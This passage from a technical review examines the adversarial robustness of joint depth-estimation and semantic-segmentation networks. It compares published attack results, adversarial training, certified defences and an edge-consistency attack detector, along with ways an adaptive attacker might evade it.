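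The same effect may have contributed to the large gains in the 110-pair test. Mao and colleagues used PGD there too, and chose each auxiliary weight by the model's score under attack. They report that extra PGD steps made no difference, but this can't rule out gradient masking. Running APGD on the same models would rule it out.

### Depth and segmentation in both directions

The table shows Ghamizi and colleagues' results for z-buffer depth and segmentation, with attacks on one task at a time. Each value is the relative vulnerability v of the attacked task.

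| Attack and weights | Depth only | Depth, with segmentation added | Segmentation only | Segmentation, with depth added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, equal | 5.61 | 5.74 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| PGD, tuned | – | 1.25 | – | 0.52 |
| APGD, equal | 23.88 | 17.17 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| APGD, tuned | 23.19 | 18.27 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| WGD, equal | 13.57 | 12.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| WGD, tuned | 13.55 | 12.66 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

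Under APGD, adding segmentation reduces depth's vulnerability by 28% with equal task weights and by 21% with tuned weights. A single-task network has no task weights to tune, so its value should be the same in both APGD rows, but the values differ by 3% for depth and 17% for occlusion edges. These differences give a rough idea of how much chance could affect the results, and both reductions for depth are larger.

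The depth output is still badly damaged. The paper gives mean squared error as its measure for depth, so the joint model's v of 17.2 means that its squared error grew about 18-fold, and the single-task model's v of 23.9 means that it grew about 25-fold. Ignoring differences between images, RMSE rose to 4.3 times its clean value for the joint model and 5.0 times for the single-task model.

Adding depth doesn't help segmentation under any of the three attacks when the weights are equal. But under APGD and WGD, v is between 0.88 and 0.94 for every segmentation model in the study, whatever the auxiliary task. v has a ceiling for segmentation, and these attacks have probably almost reached it. If both models have lost nearly all their accuracy, a difference between 0.89 and 0.91 is weak evidence that one is more robust. Smaller attack budgets, at which the models still label some pixels correctly,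 would give a fairer comparison.

These results conflict with those from the 110 pairs, where adding depth improved segmentation under attack by 6 points and adding segmentation more than halved the depth error. Both teams used Taskonomy, ResNet-18 and PGD, but with different budgets, numbers of steps and task weights. Whether the second task helps, and by how much, may depend on these choices.

Both studies and the Cityscapes experiments show a larger and more consistent benefit for depth than for segmentation. One possible reason is that an object's class constrains its distance. A network that recognises a car can use the typical size of cars to estimate how far away it is, whereas the distance to a surface gives less information about what the surface is. None of the experiments tests this explanation.

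### Choosing an auxiliary task by clean accuracy

Training and attacking a model for every possible auxiliary task takes a lot of computation, so Ghamizi and colleagues test three less demanding ways to predict the final vulnerability. Training for 50 epochs instead of 150 gave a correlation of 0.55 with the final vulnerability. Using a small encoder, ResNet-18, to predict the vulnerability of ResNet-50 gave a correlation of 0.94. Performance on clean images had the highest correlation, 0.98, which suggests that a developer could choose the auxiliary task without running any attacks.

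The definition of v may explain part of this result, because the clean error is its denominator. If several models have the same error under attack, their values of v differ only because their clean errors differ, so clean accuracy predicts v very well.

Combining different main tasks can also inflate the correlation. The p-values reported with the three correlations fit a sample of about 25, the number of cells in the table of five main tasks and five auxiliary tasks, where cells that pair a task with itself hold the single-task models. Vulnerability varies far more between main tasks than within them, from about 1 for segmentation to 18 for occlusion edges under PGD. Predicting each model's v from only the average for its main task gives a correlation of 0.96 with the PGD results. This prediction ignores the auxiliary task, so a correlation of 0.94 or 0.98 over all the tasks doesn't show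 that the guide can choose between auxiliary tasks.

Within a single main task, the results from the 110 pairs can be compared using the scores rather than v. For the ten joint models with segmentation as the main task, the correlation between clean and attacked mIoU is 0.42. For the ten with z-buffer depth, the correlation between clean and attacked error is −0.52, so models that were more accurate on clean images tended to do worse under attack.

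| Auxiliary task for z-buffer depth | Clean error (× 10⁻²) | Attacked error (× 10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85 | 11.49 |
| Reshading (predicting the scene's shading under a new light) | 2.51 | 12.41 |
| Segmentation | 2.73 | 4.71 |
| Surface curvature | 4.69 | 5.04 |

A developer who chose an auxiliary task by clean accuracy would pick reshading, which gave the highest error under attack of all ten tasks. These results don't support using clean accuracy as a substitute for testing under attack, though ten models and one attack, PGD, are too few to show that clean accuracy generally misleads. Segmentation looks like the best auxiliary task for depth here because it does well both on clean images and under attack.

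### Evidence since 2022

Later studies have tested parts of the question but have not repeated the original comparison. In the NYUv2 tests by Zhang and colleagues, APGD damaged depth estimation much more in a model with a fully shared encoder than in a separate network, while the damage to segmentation was about the same. The APGD result for depth on Taskonomy was the opposite. The shared model also learned surface normals and was smaller than the separate networks combined, so sharing alone may not be the cause.

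The imbalance between depth and segmentation also fits the earlier results of *UniNet* (Gurulingan, Arani and Zonooz, 2021), which used attacks to examine how tasks in one network affect each other. Semantic tasks, such as segmentation, and geometric tasks, such as depth, influenced each other unequally.

A shared encoder can also help an attack spread. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) tested this on driving images with networks for object detection and for instance segmentation, which outlines each object individually. Every network was trained separately, but some used the same type of encoder. The table gives mean average precision (mAP) after 40 steps of PGD at ε = 16.

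| Attack made on | Effect measured on | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with ResNet-50 | Segmentation network with ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| Detector with a Swin transformer | Segmentation network with ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 10.1 |
| Segmentation network with ResNet-50 | Detector with ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 8.8 |
| Segmentation network with a Swin transformer | Detector with ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 24.7 |

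Chen and colleagues found that attacks transferred much better between networks with the same type of encoder. They suggest that giving each task a different encoder may be more robust than sharing one. Their experiment included neither depth estimation nor a joint model, so it supports this suggestion only indirectly. They also say that the benefits of multi-task learning for robustness have been well explored, but repeat Ghamizi and colleagues' warning that adding a vulnerable task can make a model less robust.

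### How to test a particular joint model

To find out whether learning depth makes a particular segmentation model more robust, a developer needs to compare two networks that differ only in the depth task. Both should have the same encoder and segmentation decoder and train on the same images for the same number of steps. If the depth task adds video, the segmentation-only network should process that video too. For example, it can keep the depth decoder but block the decoder's gradient before it reaches the encoder, as Klingner and colleagues did at λ = 1.

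Repeating the training from several random starting points would show how much the results vary by chance. The developer should choose the task weights before running the final attacks, and give the single-task network as many attempts as the joint one. The attacks should include APGD and one that uses a segmentation loss other than cross-entropy, at budgets small enough to leave some of the output intact. Reversing the roles of the tasks would show whether learning segmentation protects depth estimation, which existing results suggest is the more promising direction.

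## Adversarial training and certified defences

In adversarial training, a developer attacks a joint model throughout training and teaches it to give the right answers anyway. This has raised scores under attack far more than adding a second task has, but it doesn't prove that a stronger attack will fail. Certified defences give such a proof, though so far only for small perturbations or small patches.

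### The min-max objective and its choices

Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as

minimise over θ: average over images of ( max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) )

where θ stands for the network's weights. PGD approximates the inner maximum for each training image. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the altered image, and the next batch faces a new attack on the updated weights.

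For a joint model, L is the weighted sum of the segmentation and depth losses, but the developer can generate the examples with a different loss. If PGD maximises the sum, one task's loss can dominate, and the examples then barely change the other task's output. Attacking only segmentation has the same drawback, since it barely changed the predicted distances in the driving network that Sobh and colleagues tested. Generating a separate set of examples against each task avoids this but requires a PGD run for each set.

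Each attack step takes about as long as an ordinary training step, so adversarial training with k attack steps takes about k + 1 times as long as ordinary training. Using two sets of adversarial examples, each made with five attack steps, takes about 12 times as long.

Adversarial training with one-step attacks saves time but tends to fail. Gu and colleagues explain that a classifier trained on ordinary one-step examples resists only one-step attacks, because its gradients become misleading. Some of these classifiers score higher on attacked images than on clean ones, a problem known as label leaking. For segmentation, a one-step attack is also too weak to fool most of the pixels.

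The developer must also decide how much clean accuracy to give up, for example by setting β in

(1 − β) · L(x) + β · L(x + δ)

With β = 1, the network trains only on attacked images. Many segmentation papers use β = ½, which keeps accuracy on clean images higher. But in Halmosi and Jelasity's tests, the models trained half on clean images were the ones that collapsed under stronger attacks.

### Training a joint model on attacked images

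Mao and colleagues adversarially trained single-task and joint networks on Cityscapes, then attacked each network's main task at ε = 4. The table compares the results with those of standard training. The last row combines results from two networks, one with segmentation as its main task and one with depth. Both attacks used 100 steps.

| Training | Clean mIoU | mIoU under Houdini | Clean depth error | Depth error under PGD |
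|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one task | 48.58 | 5.04 | 1.80 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, one task | 41.95 | 17.05 | 2.24 | 2.85 |
| Adversarial, both tasks | 43.27 | 19.45 | 2.07 | 2.61 |

Most of the improvement comes from adversarial training rather than the second task. Adversarial training raised the single-task network's mIoU under Houdini by 12 points, and the second task added another 2.4. Adversarial training also cut the depth error under PGD by 74%, and the second task cut the remaining error by 8%. On clean images, adversarial training lowered mIoU by 6.6 points and raised depth error by 24%, and the second task recovered part of both losses.

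Adding segmentation reduced depth error by almost the same proportion on clean images (7.6%) as on attacked ones (8.4%). The joint network therefore seems to be better at depth estimation in general, not more resistant to attacks. Segmentation improved more under attack (14%) than on clean images (3%).

According to the printed algorithm, the joint networks also took twice as many training steps in the same 200 epochs. For each batch, Mao and colleagues made one set of attacked images for a single-task network but two for a joint network: one against the main task and one against the weighted sum of the tasks. The network took a training step on each set. The auxiliary task's weight was only 0.01, so the two sets must have been very similar unless that task's gradient was much larger than the main task's. A fairer comparison would also give the single-task network two sets, made from different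 random starting points.

Learning to reconstruct the image instead of predicting depth raised mIoU under the Houdini attack by only 0.3 points. With standard training, reconstruction had seemed to help segmentation more than depth prediction did. The paper reports only one score per network, so chance may explain this reversal.

The depth error was 2.85 after 50 steps of PGD, after 100 steps, and under the attack with momentum. These attacks had evidently converged, whereas the error of the network with standard training was still rising after 50 steps. But all three attacks use the same kind of loss, and none of the tests measured the robustness of both outputs of one network together. With an auxiliary weight of 0.01, the networks were also closer to single-task models than to a balanced joint model.

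In papers on joint models, "adversarial training" can also mean the method behind generative adversarial networks, in which a second network learns to tell predicted maps from real ones. *MT-Depth* (2025) uses the term in this sense when it says that SwinMTL, a 2024 network for depth and segmentation, refines its predictions with adversarial training. No attacker alters the input in this method, and Xu, Zhao and Jia (2020) warn in *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation* that it can't guarantee a defence.

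*RobuMTL* (Shaffee and Reda, 2026) presents a joint model that copes with rain, snow, fog, noise and blur. The "adv" in its main score stands for adverse weather, but could be mistaken for "adversarial". A small classifier identifies the type of disturbance and selects matching adjustments to the encoder's weights. On PASCAL images with simulated disturbances, the model reached a segmentation mIoU of 63.9, compared with 58.6 for an ordinary joint model trained on the same kinds of images. The paper does not test adversarial attacks. An attacker could also try to make the classifier choose the wrong adjustments.

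### Segmentation: dividing the pixels

The method by Xu and colleagues is DDC-AT, which stronger attacks later broke. It starts from the observation that an attack changes the predicted class of some pixels but not of others. If the clean and attacked versions of a pixel lie on opposite sides of a class boundary, learning both at once is difficult. DDC-AT therefore adds two temporary branches to the network:

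1. The program attacks the image with three steps and notes which pixels change class.
2. An auxiliary branch learns the clean versions of these sensitive pixels. The main branch learns all other clean pixels and every attacked pixel.
3. A mask branch learns to predict which clean pixels are sensitive.
4. As training continues, fewer pixels change class under attack, and more of the clean pixels move to the main branch.

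After training, the developer discards the two extra branches, so the defence adds no computation at inference. On Cityscapes, PSPNet's clean mIoU was 74.6 with standard training, 71.7 with DDC-AT and 69.0 with plain adversarial training.

The evaluation used very short attacks. Xu and colleagues wrote that the attack had converged after six steps, because using 10 or 20 changed mean mIoU by no more than 2.5%. But when Gu and colleagues attacked the released PSPNet on PASCAL VOC, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 20 lowered its mIoU by more than 9 points.

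Xu and colleagues also compared DDC-AT with two earlier defences based on multi-task learning. Under a two-step attack on Cityscapes, PSPNet had an mIoU of 26.2 with no defence, 30.3 and 38.4 with the two multi-task defences, 46.7 with plain adversarial training and 50.2 with DDC-AT. Two steps are too few to measure robustness, but the ranking agrees with Mao and colleagues' finding that training on attacked images helps more than adding tasks.

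### Segmentation: stronger examples

Gu and colleagues trained segmentation models on adversarial examples from SegPGD, an attack that first targets the pixels the model still classifies correctly. The table shows their results for PSPNet on Cityscapes.

| Training examples | Clean mIoU | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT, 3 steps | 71.9 | 24.4 | 13.0 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 71.3 | 28.8 | 4.0 |
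| SegPGD, 3 steps | 71.0 | 33.5 | 13.0 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 69.9 | 26.0 | 22.8 |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 70.2 | 27.1 | 23.1 |

Training on SegPGD examples instead of PGD examples helps a lot with three attack steps but hardly at all with seven. Increasing the number of PGD training steps from three to seven raised mIoU under the 100-step attack by 19 points but doubled the training computation. A tester who stopped at 10 attack steps would have chosen the three-step SegPGD model, which keeps little more than half the mIoU of the seven-step models under 100 steps. Even the seven-step scores may be too high, since Halmosi and colleagues reduced the scores of retrained SegPGD models to practically zero.

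Song and colleagues generated training examples with EroSeg, their 2026 erosion attack, which spreads errors from low-confidence pixels to more confident ones. Across two networks and two datasets, training on seven-step EroSeg examples gave an mIoU 0.7 to 3.9 points higher under 20-step PGD than training on PGD examples did, and a clean mIoU 2.0 to 7.0 points higher. The gains remain unproven against attacks longer than 20 steps.

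Researchers disagree about how much the training attack's loss matters. Gu and colleagues found that models trained on SegPGD examples did better than models trained on ordinary PGD examples. Song and colleagues found the reverse in seven of eight comparisons under 20 steps of PGD. Croce and colleagues tried training with their own attack losses and saw no improvement over cross-entropy. They had expected this because the Jensen–Shannon loss ignores confidently misclassified pixels, which are the ones that most need correcting.

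### Segmentation: starting from a robust classifier

Developers usually initialise a segmentation encoder with a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Croce and colleagues use an adversarially trained classifier instead and give the decoder random weights. They then run PGD with cross-entropy at ε = 4. Robust classifiers are publicly available, so most developers don't have to train one.

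The table shows mIoU for UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T encoder on PASCAL VOC under the ensemble attack SEA. Training compute is epochs × (attack steps + 1), excluding the training of the original classifier.

| Starting classifier | Attack steps | Epochs | Cost | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 150 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 |
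| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 300 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 |

With two attack steps and 50 epochs of adversarial training, the model gains robustness only if it starts from a robust classifier. Starting from an ordinary classifier gives about the same robustness with six times as much training. This suggests that some earlier segmentation defences may have failed partly because their training was too short.

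The five-step model with the robust start lost only about 2 points of clean mIoU compared with normal training. The trade-off was worse on ADE20K, where the same design scored 4.7 points lower on clean images than a model trained with two steps from an ordinary classifier, though that model's mIoU fell to 0.0 at ε = 4.

Robustness also depends on the architecture. PSPNet with a ResNet-50 encoder, given the same robust initialisation and five-step adversarial training on PASCAL VOC, scored 68.9 mIoU on clean images but only 11.2 under attack at ε = 8, a third of UPerNet's score at the same ε.

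### Depth training without measured distances

Adversarial training needs a correct answer for each attacked image. For segmentation, this is the labelled class map. Many depth networks learn from video without measured distances, so they lack this answer. Using their predictions on the unattacked images instead would also teach them to repeat their existing mistakes.

Cheng, Liang and colleagues avoid this problem in *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2023) by using view synthesis, the principle by which these networks already learn. The method places a picture of an object, such as a car, into two views of a scene taken from known camera positions. It alters the object in one view and gives that view to the depth network. It then uses the predicted depth to reconstruct that view from the other, unaltered one, and the loss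 compares the reconstruction with the clean original. If the perturbation has changed the predicted depth, the two no longer match. The altered image is only the network's input, so the network can't lower its loss by reproducing the perturbation.

Adversarial training against patches uses an attack that limits the number of changed pixels (ℓ0) rather than the size of each change. A patch covering 1% of a 640 by 192 image changes about 1,230 pixels, possibly by the full brightness range. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 excludes such a patch. An ℓ0 budget of 1,230 pixels allows it anywhere in the image, but also allows many scattered patterns that nobody could print.

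The paper reports that its method resists digital and physical attacks better than supervised training or contrastive learning, which brings the features of related images closer together. It also reports almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024) reaches the same conclusions. Mao and colleagues' depth network, by contrast, became 24% less accurate on clean images. These results are compatible because an attack on one object leaves most of the image intact, while an ℓ∞ attack may change every pixel.

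For a joint model, this method could supply the depth part of the loss. The segmentation part would still need a class map, but the placed object's outline and class are known, so the program could generate correct labels for both tasks on the altered object.

### Robust encoders for several decoders

A robust encoder is attractive for a joint model because both decoders use its features. The developer can train it without labels from either task:

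minimise over φ: average over images of ( max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖E_φ(x + δ) − E₀(x)‖² )

The new encoder E_φ learns to map an attacked image to the features that the original encoder E₀ produces for the clean version, so existing decoders should continue to work. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Robust CLIP* for an encoder that feeds vision-language models.

How much a robust encoder protects depth and segmentation depends on the decoders. If a decoder's output changes by at most K times the change in its input, a feature error of size r can change the output by at most K·r. Training a decoder only on clean features does not penalise a large K. Croce and colleagues continued adversarial training after attaching their decoder, so their results don't show that a robust encoder is enough by itself. A depth decoder may also need fine detail that the encoder has learned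 to discard because attackers can alter it easily.

### Cleaning the input first

Some defences leave the model unchanged and try to remove the perturbation from the image. One clean-up step then protects both outputs. For segmentation, researchers have used autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a clean image from a noisy one, and Wiener filters, which work on spatial frequencies. A Wiener filter multiplies each frequency by

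S / (S + N)

where S is the typical strength of clean images at that frequency and N the typical strength of the perturbation. If the two are equally strong, the filter halves that frequency. If clean images are nine times as strong, it keeps 90%.

An attacker who knows the filter can shift the perturbation to the frequencies it keeps. The filter is linear, so PGD can compute gradients through it and make this adjustment automatically. Croce and colleagues note that tests of both kinds of clean-up used only attacks with limited budgets, and that stronger evaluations have broken similar defences for classifiers.

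In their 2025 work on DINOv2, Lao and colleagues clean up the features instead. Their defence shifts the image slightly in several directions, computes the features of each copy, shifts the features back and averages them. A perturbation tuned to exact pixel positions should partly cancel out. An adaptive attack would average its gradient over the same shifts, which takes more computation per step but doesn't make the attack fundamentally harder.

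Clean-up also removes real detail and takes time. Shaffee and Reda say that restoring weather-damaged images adds delay and memory use, and doesn't benefit all tasks consistently. A filter that smooths a road surface may improve segmentation but remove texture that the depth decoder relies on.

### Certifying class labels with random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on any particular attack. It runs the network on many copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and assigns each pixel the class the network predicts most often.

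Suppose a class wins at a pixel with probability τ, where τ is above one half. Altering the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds still overlap. The attacker can therefore lower the probability at most to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(τ) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half, and the class keeps its majority, as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below

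R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) adapted the method to segmentation in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*. The noisy copies of an image nearly always disagree on some pixels, so a certificate that had to cover every pixel would fail. Their method therefore fixes τ in advance and leaves a pixel unlabelled if the test can't confirm that its leading class reaches τ. All the other pixels get the same radius R.

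The program can only estimate τ from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Confirming τ = 0.75 at one pixel with an error probability of 0.001 takes 25 copies that all agree. Keeping the same error probability for all 231,200 pixels together takes only 67, but the network still has to run 67 times instead of once, and more often if some copies disagree.

The guarantee covers only very small perturbations. With σ = 0.25 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, and τ = 0.75, the certified radius R is 0.17. A perturbation of this size could change one colour value by 43 levels out of 255, or all 693,600 values by 0.05 of a level each. Changing every value by 4 levels gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 13, nearly 80 times R. More noise would increase R, but σ = 0.25 already typically changes each value by 64 levels, and the network has to segment these noisy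 images accurately.

The certificate also guarantees only that the label won't change. If the smoothed network labels a pedestrian as road on the clean image, that wrong label can be certified too.

### Why depth needs an interval

For depth, a useful certificate has to limit how far the prediction can move. It can't guarantee that the prediction stays the same, as a segmentation certificate can for a label, because almost any perturbation changes a continuous value slightly, for example from 12.00 metres to 12.01.

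Median smoothing, which Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020) developed for the coordinates of detected objects in *Detection as Regression*, provides such a limit. The program takes the median of the predictions for the noisy copies. For any perturbation with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ R, the new median lies between two percentiles of the predictions for the original image:

Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ)

With σ = 0.25 and R = 0.17, these are the 25th and 75th percentiles. If they put a pedestrian at 11 and 14 metres, no perturbation within the radius can move the median out of that range. Whether that is precise enough depends on how the car uses the distance. If the noise makes the predictions vary from 8 to 40 metres, the certificate is valid but useless. Using the mean instead of the median would let a few extreme predictions move the result much further.

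A joint model can use the same noisy copies of the input for both certificates, because each run produces a segmentation map and a depth map. If both tests hold at the same radius R, no perturbation within R changes the certified labels or moves the certified depths out of their intervals. This joint guarantee requires splitting the permitted error probability between the segmentation labels and the depth intervals.

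### Certifying against patches by masking

A patch changes a few pixels by large amounts, which quickly exceeds any realistic ℓ2 radius. Masking relies instead on the patch's limited size. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) applies masking to segmentation by hiding parts of the image, filling the gaps with another network and segmenting the results.

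Suppose a program divides the image into vertical bands and makes seven versions of it, each showing every seventh band. A patch no wider than one band can touch at most two neighbouring bands, and so affect at most two versions. The class predicted for a pixel in each version counts as one vote. If "pedestrian" wins by six votes to one, changing two votes leaves it ahead by four to three, and the label is certified. If it wins by five to two, the same change reverses the result. In general, the winning class needs a lead of more than twice the number of versions that the patch can affect.

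The guarantee holds for any pattern on the patch and any position, even if the attacker knows the whole defence. But each version contains only a seventh of the original image, so the filling network has to predict the rest, and small or distant objects may disappear. The defence also requires running both networks seven times.

The program can hide less of the image if it only needs to raise an alarm. It uses narrow masks, placed so that any possible patch is completely covered by at least one of them. The image with that mask is the same as it would be without the patch, so its label is the same too. If every masked version gets the same label as the unmasked image, the patch can't have changed the label. If any label differs, the program raises an alarm, though it can't determine the right label. Masked versions of clean images can also disagree, which causes false alarms.

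For depth, the program can again replace the vote with a median. With seven predictions for a pixel, the median is the fourth smallest. Changing any two predictions to any values can move the median only as far as the second or sixth smallest of the original predictions, which gives a certified interval. This interval will be wide wherever the seven versions disagree about distance, which may be often, because depth networks use an object's surroundings to judge how far away it is. The certificate also depends on the assumed patch size. A texture that covers a whole car can span many bands and affect all seven versions, so no vote or median would be certified.

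## Detecting an attack from disagreement between the outputs

A joint model already produces a depth map and a segmentation map of the same scene, so a program can compare them and raise an alarm when they disagree. At the outline of a pedestrian standing in front of a building, for example, the class, the depth and the colours in the photograph usually all change. An attack tends to break this match because it moves the boundaries in the output maps much more than those in the photograph. The alarm can't restore the correct maps, but it can warn the vehicle's planning software not to rely on them.

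### Three comparisons and a vote

In their 2022 paper on detection, Klingner and colleagues built such a check for a joint model with a ResNet-18 encoder:

1. Extract edges from the photograph, the class map and the depth map by comparing neighbouring pixels. An image edge is the average colour difference between two neighbours. A class edge is 1 if they have different classes and 0 otherwise. A depth edge is their difference in inverse depth, after dividing the inverse depths by their average over the image.
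2. Compare the edge maps in pairs (image with classes, image with depth, classes with depth) using SSIM, a measure of local structural similarity. Identical maps score 1.
3. Compare each score with a threshold, set so that a chosen share of clean images falls below it.
4. Raise an alarm if at least two of the three scores are too low.

Each map appears in two of the comparisons, so misplaced edges in one output can be enough to raise an alarm. A single low score does not raise one, which reduces false alarms. If each score fell below its threshold on 13.5% of clean images, independently of the others, at least two would do so on only 5%. In practice the scores share maps and tend to fall together, so the thresholds have to be lower to keep the false alarm rate at 5%.

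The edges don't match well even on clean images, since shadows and road markings change the colour but not the depth. On KITTI, the average similarity was 0.20 between image and classes, 0.34 between image and depth, and 0.41 between classes and depth. Klingner and colleagues therefore added a training loss equal to one minus the average similarity. The loss uses the class probabilities because the class map changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

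This raised the three averages only to 0.21, 0.36 and 0.44. Aligning a single pair more strongly raised the similarity of image and depth to 0.52 but lowered that of classes and depth to 0.24. The small overall improvement still raised the detection rate considerably, for example from 70% to 97% for FGSM at ε = 8 on KITTI.

### Detection rates and false alarms

The table shows the percentage of altered images that raise an alarm at thresholds that allow false alarms on 5% of clean images. As in the group's 2020 paper, ε is the root mean square of the change to the image.

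| Perturbation | KITTI, ε = 2 | KITTI, ε = 4 | KITTI, ε = 8 | Cityscapes, ε = 2 | Cityscapes, ε = 4 | Cityscapes, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 12 | 49 | 96 | 49 | 99 | 100 |
| PGD on segmentation | 5 | 31 | 71 | 37 | 85 | 100 |
| PGD on depth | 5 | 16 | 64 | 23 | 75 | 100 |
| PGD on both | 6 | 26 | 74 | 39 | 84 | 100 |
| PGD on both and the detector | 8 | 28 | 77 | 38 | 83 | 99 |
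| Orthogonal PGD | 9 | 26 | 62 | 37 | 89 | 100 |

The paper's main PGD detection rates, 31% and 71% on KITTI and 85% and 100% on Cityscapes, come from attacks on segmentation alone. Klingner and colleagues write that attacking both outputs makes detection easier, but the rates hardly differ. The KITTI test used 200 images, so a rate near 30% has a sampling error of about 3 points. An attack on depth alone was harder to detect at ε = 4 on both datasets.

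Gaussian noise raised more alarms than PGD at these strengths, except for a tie at 100%. Noise creates false edges all over the photograph, which lowers the scores even if the outputs remain good. At strength 4, the detector flagged 99% of noisy Cityscapes images, although a similar network in the 2020 tests kept most of its clean mIoU under that much noise. A grainy night-time picture might therefore set off the alarm without any attack.

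The model and detector together process 20 frames a second, so a 5% false-alarm rate means one false alarm a second on clean video. If one frame in 10,000 were attacked, even a detector that caught every attack would raise about 500 false alarms for each attack it detected.

The vehicle could instead wait for three alarms in a row. If frames were independent, three false alarms in a row would occur about once every 400 seconds, while an attack that the detector notices in 31% of frames would cause three alarms in a row about once every 1.7 seconds. But neighbouring frames look alike, so false alarms probably come in runs, and waiting would help less than this calculation suggests.

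Comparing the two outputs with each other adds little to detection. On Cityscapes, the full detector detected 75% of FGSM images on average over six strengths from 1 to 32. It detected 73% when it compared only the image with the depth map, and 67% when it compared only the image with the class map. A single-task network could therefore use much the same defence.

### Damage that raises no alarm

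On KITTI at ε = 2, the detector flagged PGD images no more often than clean ones. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that PGD with ε up to 4 can badly fool the network undetected. This gap matters because Croce and colleagues ruined whole class maps of an ordinary model with ε of only 2.

Klingner and colleagues suggest that the network should resist perturbations up to a strength of between 4 and 8, and that the detector should catch anything stronger. They didn't test this combination. Adversarial training might also weaken the detector, because outputs that change less under attack leave less disagreement to detect.

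Other errors leave the edges in place. If an attack makes the whole scene look 10% farther away, every inverse depth and their average shrink by the same factor. Dividing each inverse depth by the average cancels the change, so the depth edges are identical to those of the clean image. Wong and colleagues produced such shifts almost exactly. The detector could then react only to the noise in the photograph or to accidental damage to the class map.

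The class map has a similar weakness. One target map in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2018) shifts every class number by a constant, so every pixel gets the wrong class but the boundaries between classes stay where they were. Klingner and colleagues didn't test their detector against such targets.

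The check can also miss the removal of a small object, because each score is an average over the whole image. Suppose a pedestrian covers 20 by 50 pixels of a 640 by 192 image. SSIM in its original form compares windows of 11 by 11 pixels, and only about 1% of them touch the person's outline. Removing the pedestrian from a map can therefore lower the average similarity by only about 0.01, even if the affected windows go from a perfect match to no match. Klingner and colleagues suggest running the check separately on parts of the image, which would give a local change a larger effect on the score.

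### An attacker who knows the check

Klingner and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't fool their detector even with full knowledge of it. To test this, they ran PGD on

L(depth) + L(segmentation) − μ · L(edges)

where L(edges) is the edge loss from training. The attack should damage both outputs while keeping their edges consistent. They tried μ = 0.01 and μ = 1, and neither noticeably changed the detection rate. At ε = 4 on KITTI, it was 26% without the extra term and 28% with either weight.

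The extra term may have been too weak. PGD uses only the sign of the combined gradient, so the term changes the direction in which PGD moves a colour value only where it outweighs the two task losses. If the gradient of the task losses at some colour value is 1 and the edge gradient is −0.01, the weight μ has to exceed 100 to reverse that direction. Trying weights of 10, 100 and 1,000 would take little compute. For these attacks, the paper reports neither the edge similarity nor the damage to the outputs, so readers can't tell whether the term had any effect.

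The edge loss also differs from the detector. If the probability of "road" drops from 0.51 to 0.49 between two neighbouring pixels and "pavement" has the remaining probability, the detector registers a full class edge, but the loss measures almost none. The loss also uses 3 by 3 windows and averages all three comparisons, although the attacker needs only two of them to pass. An attacker could therefore improve the loss without getting any closer to escaping detection.

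Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call a related problem perturbation waste: the attack spends its budget on fooling the detector far more than necessary while the classifier is still right, or the reverse. Their remedy is to work on one goal at a time. While the classifier is right, the attack steps along the classifier's gradient, and once the classifier is wrong, it steps along the detector's. Each step also leaves out the part that would affect the other goal. With a as the gradient for the current goal and b as the other gradient, the direction is

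a − (a·b / ‖b‖²) · b

This attack broke four published detectors for image classifiers, reducing their AUC to below 0.5. The AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the original evaluation of one of these detectors, a targeted attack succeeded on 2% of images at a 5% false-alarm rate. The new attack succeeded on all images with the same perturbation limit.

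Klingner and colleagues also tried Orthogonal PGD, which slightly lowered detection on KITTI, to 62% at ε = 8, but did not lower it on Cityscapes. Orthogonal PGD needs a gradient from the detector and a rule for when the model counts as fooled. The edge detector has no direct gradient, and a class map can be right at some pixels and wrong at others. Klingner and colleagues don't explain how they handled either problem and say only that the attack "implicitly" targets the detector, so the result is weak evidence of robustness.

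A neural network detector can also learn from such attacks. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes adversarial training for the detector. The edge detector has only thresholds to adjust, so a developer would have to retrain the joint model instead.

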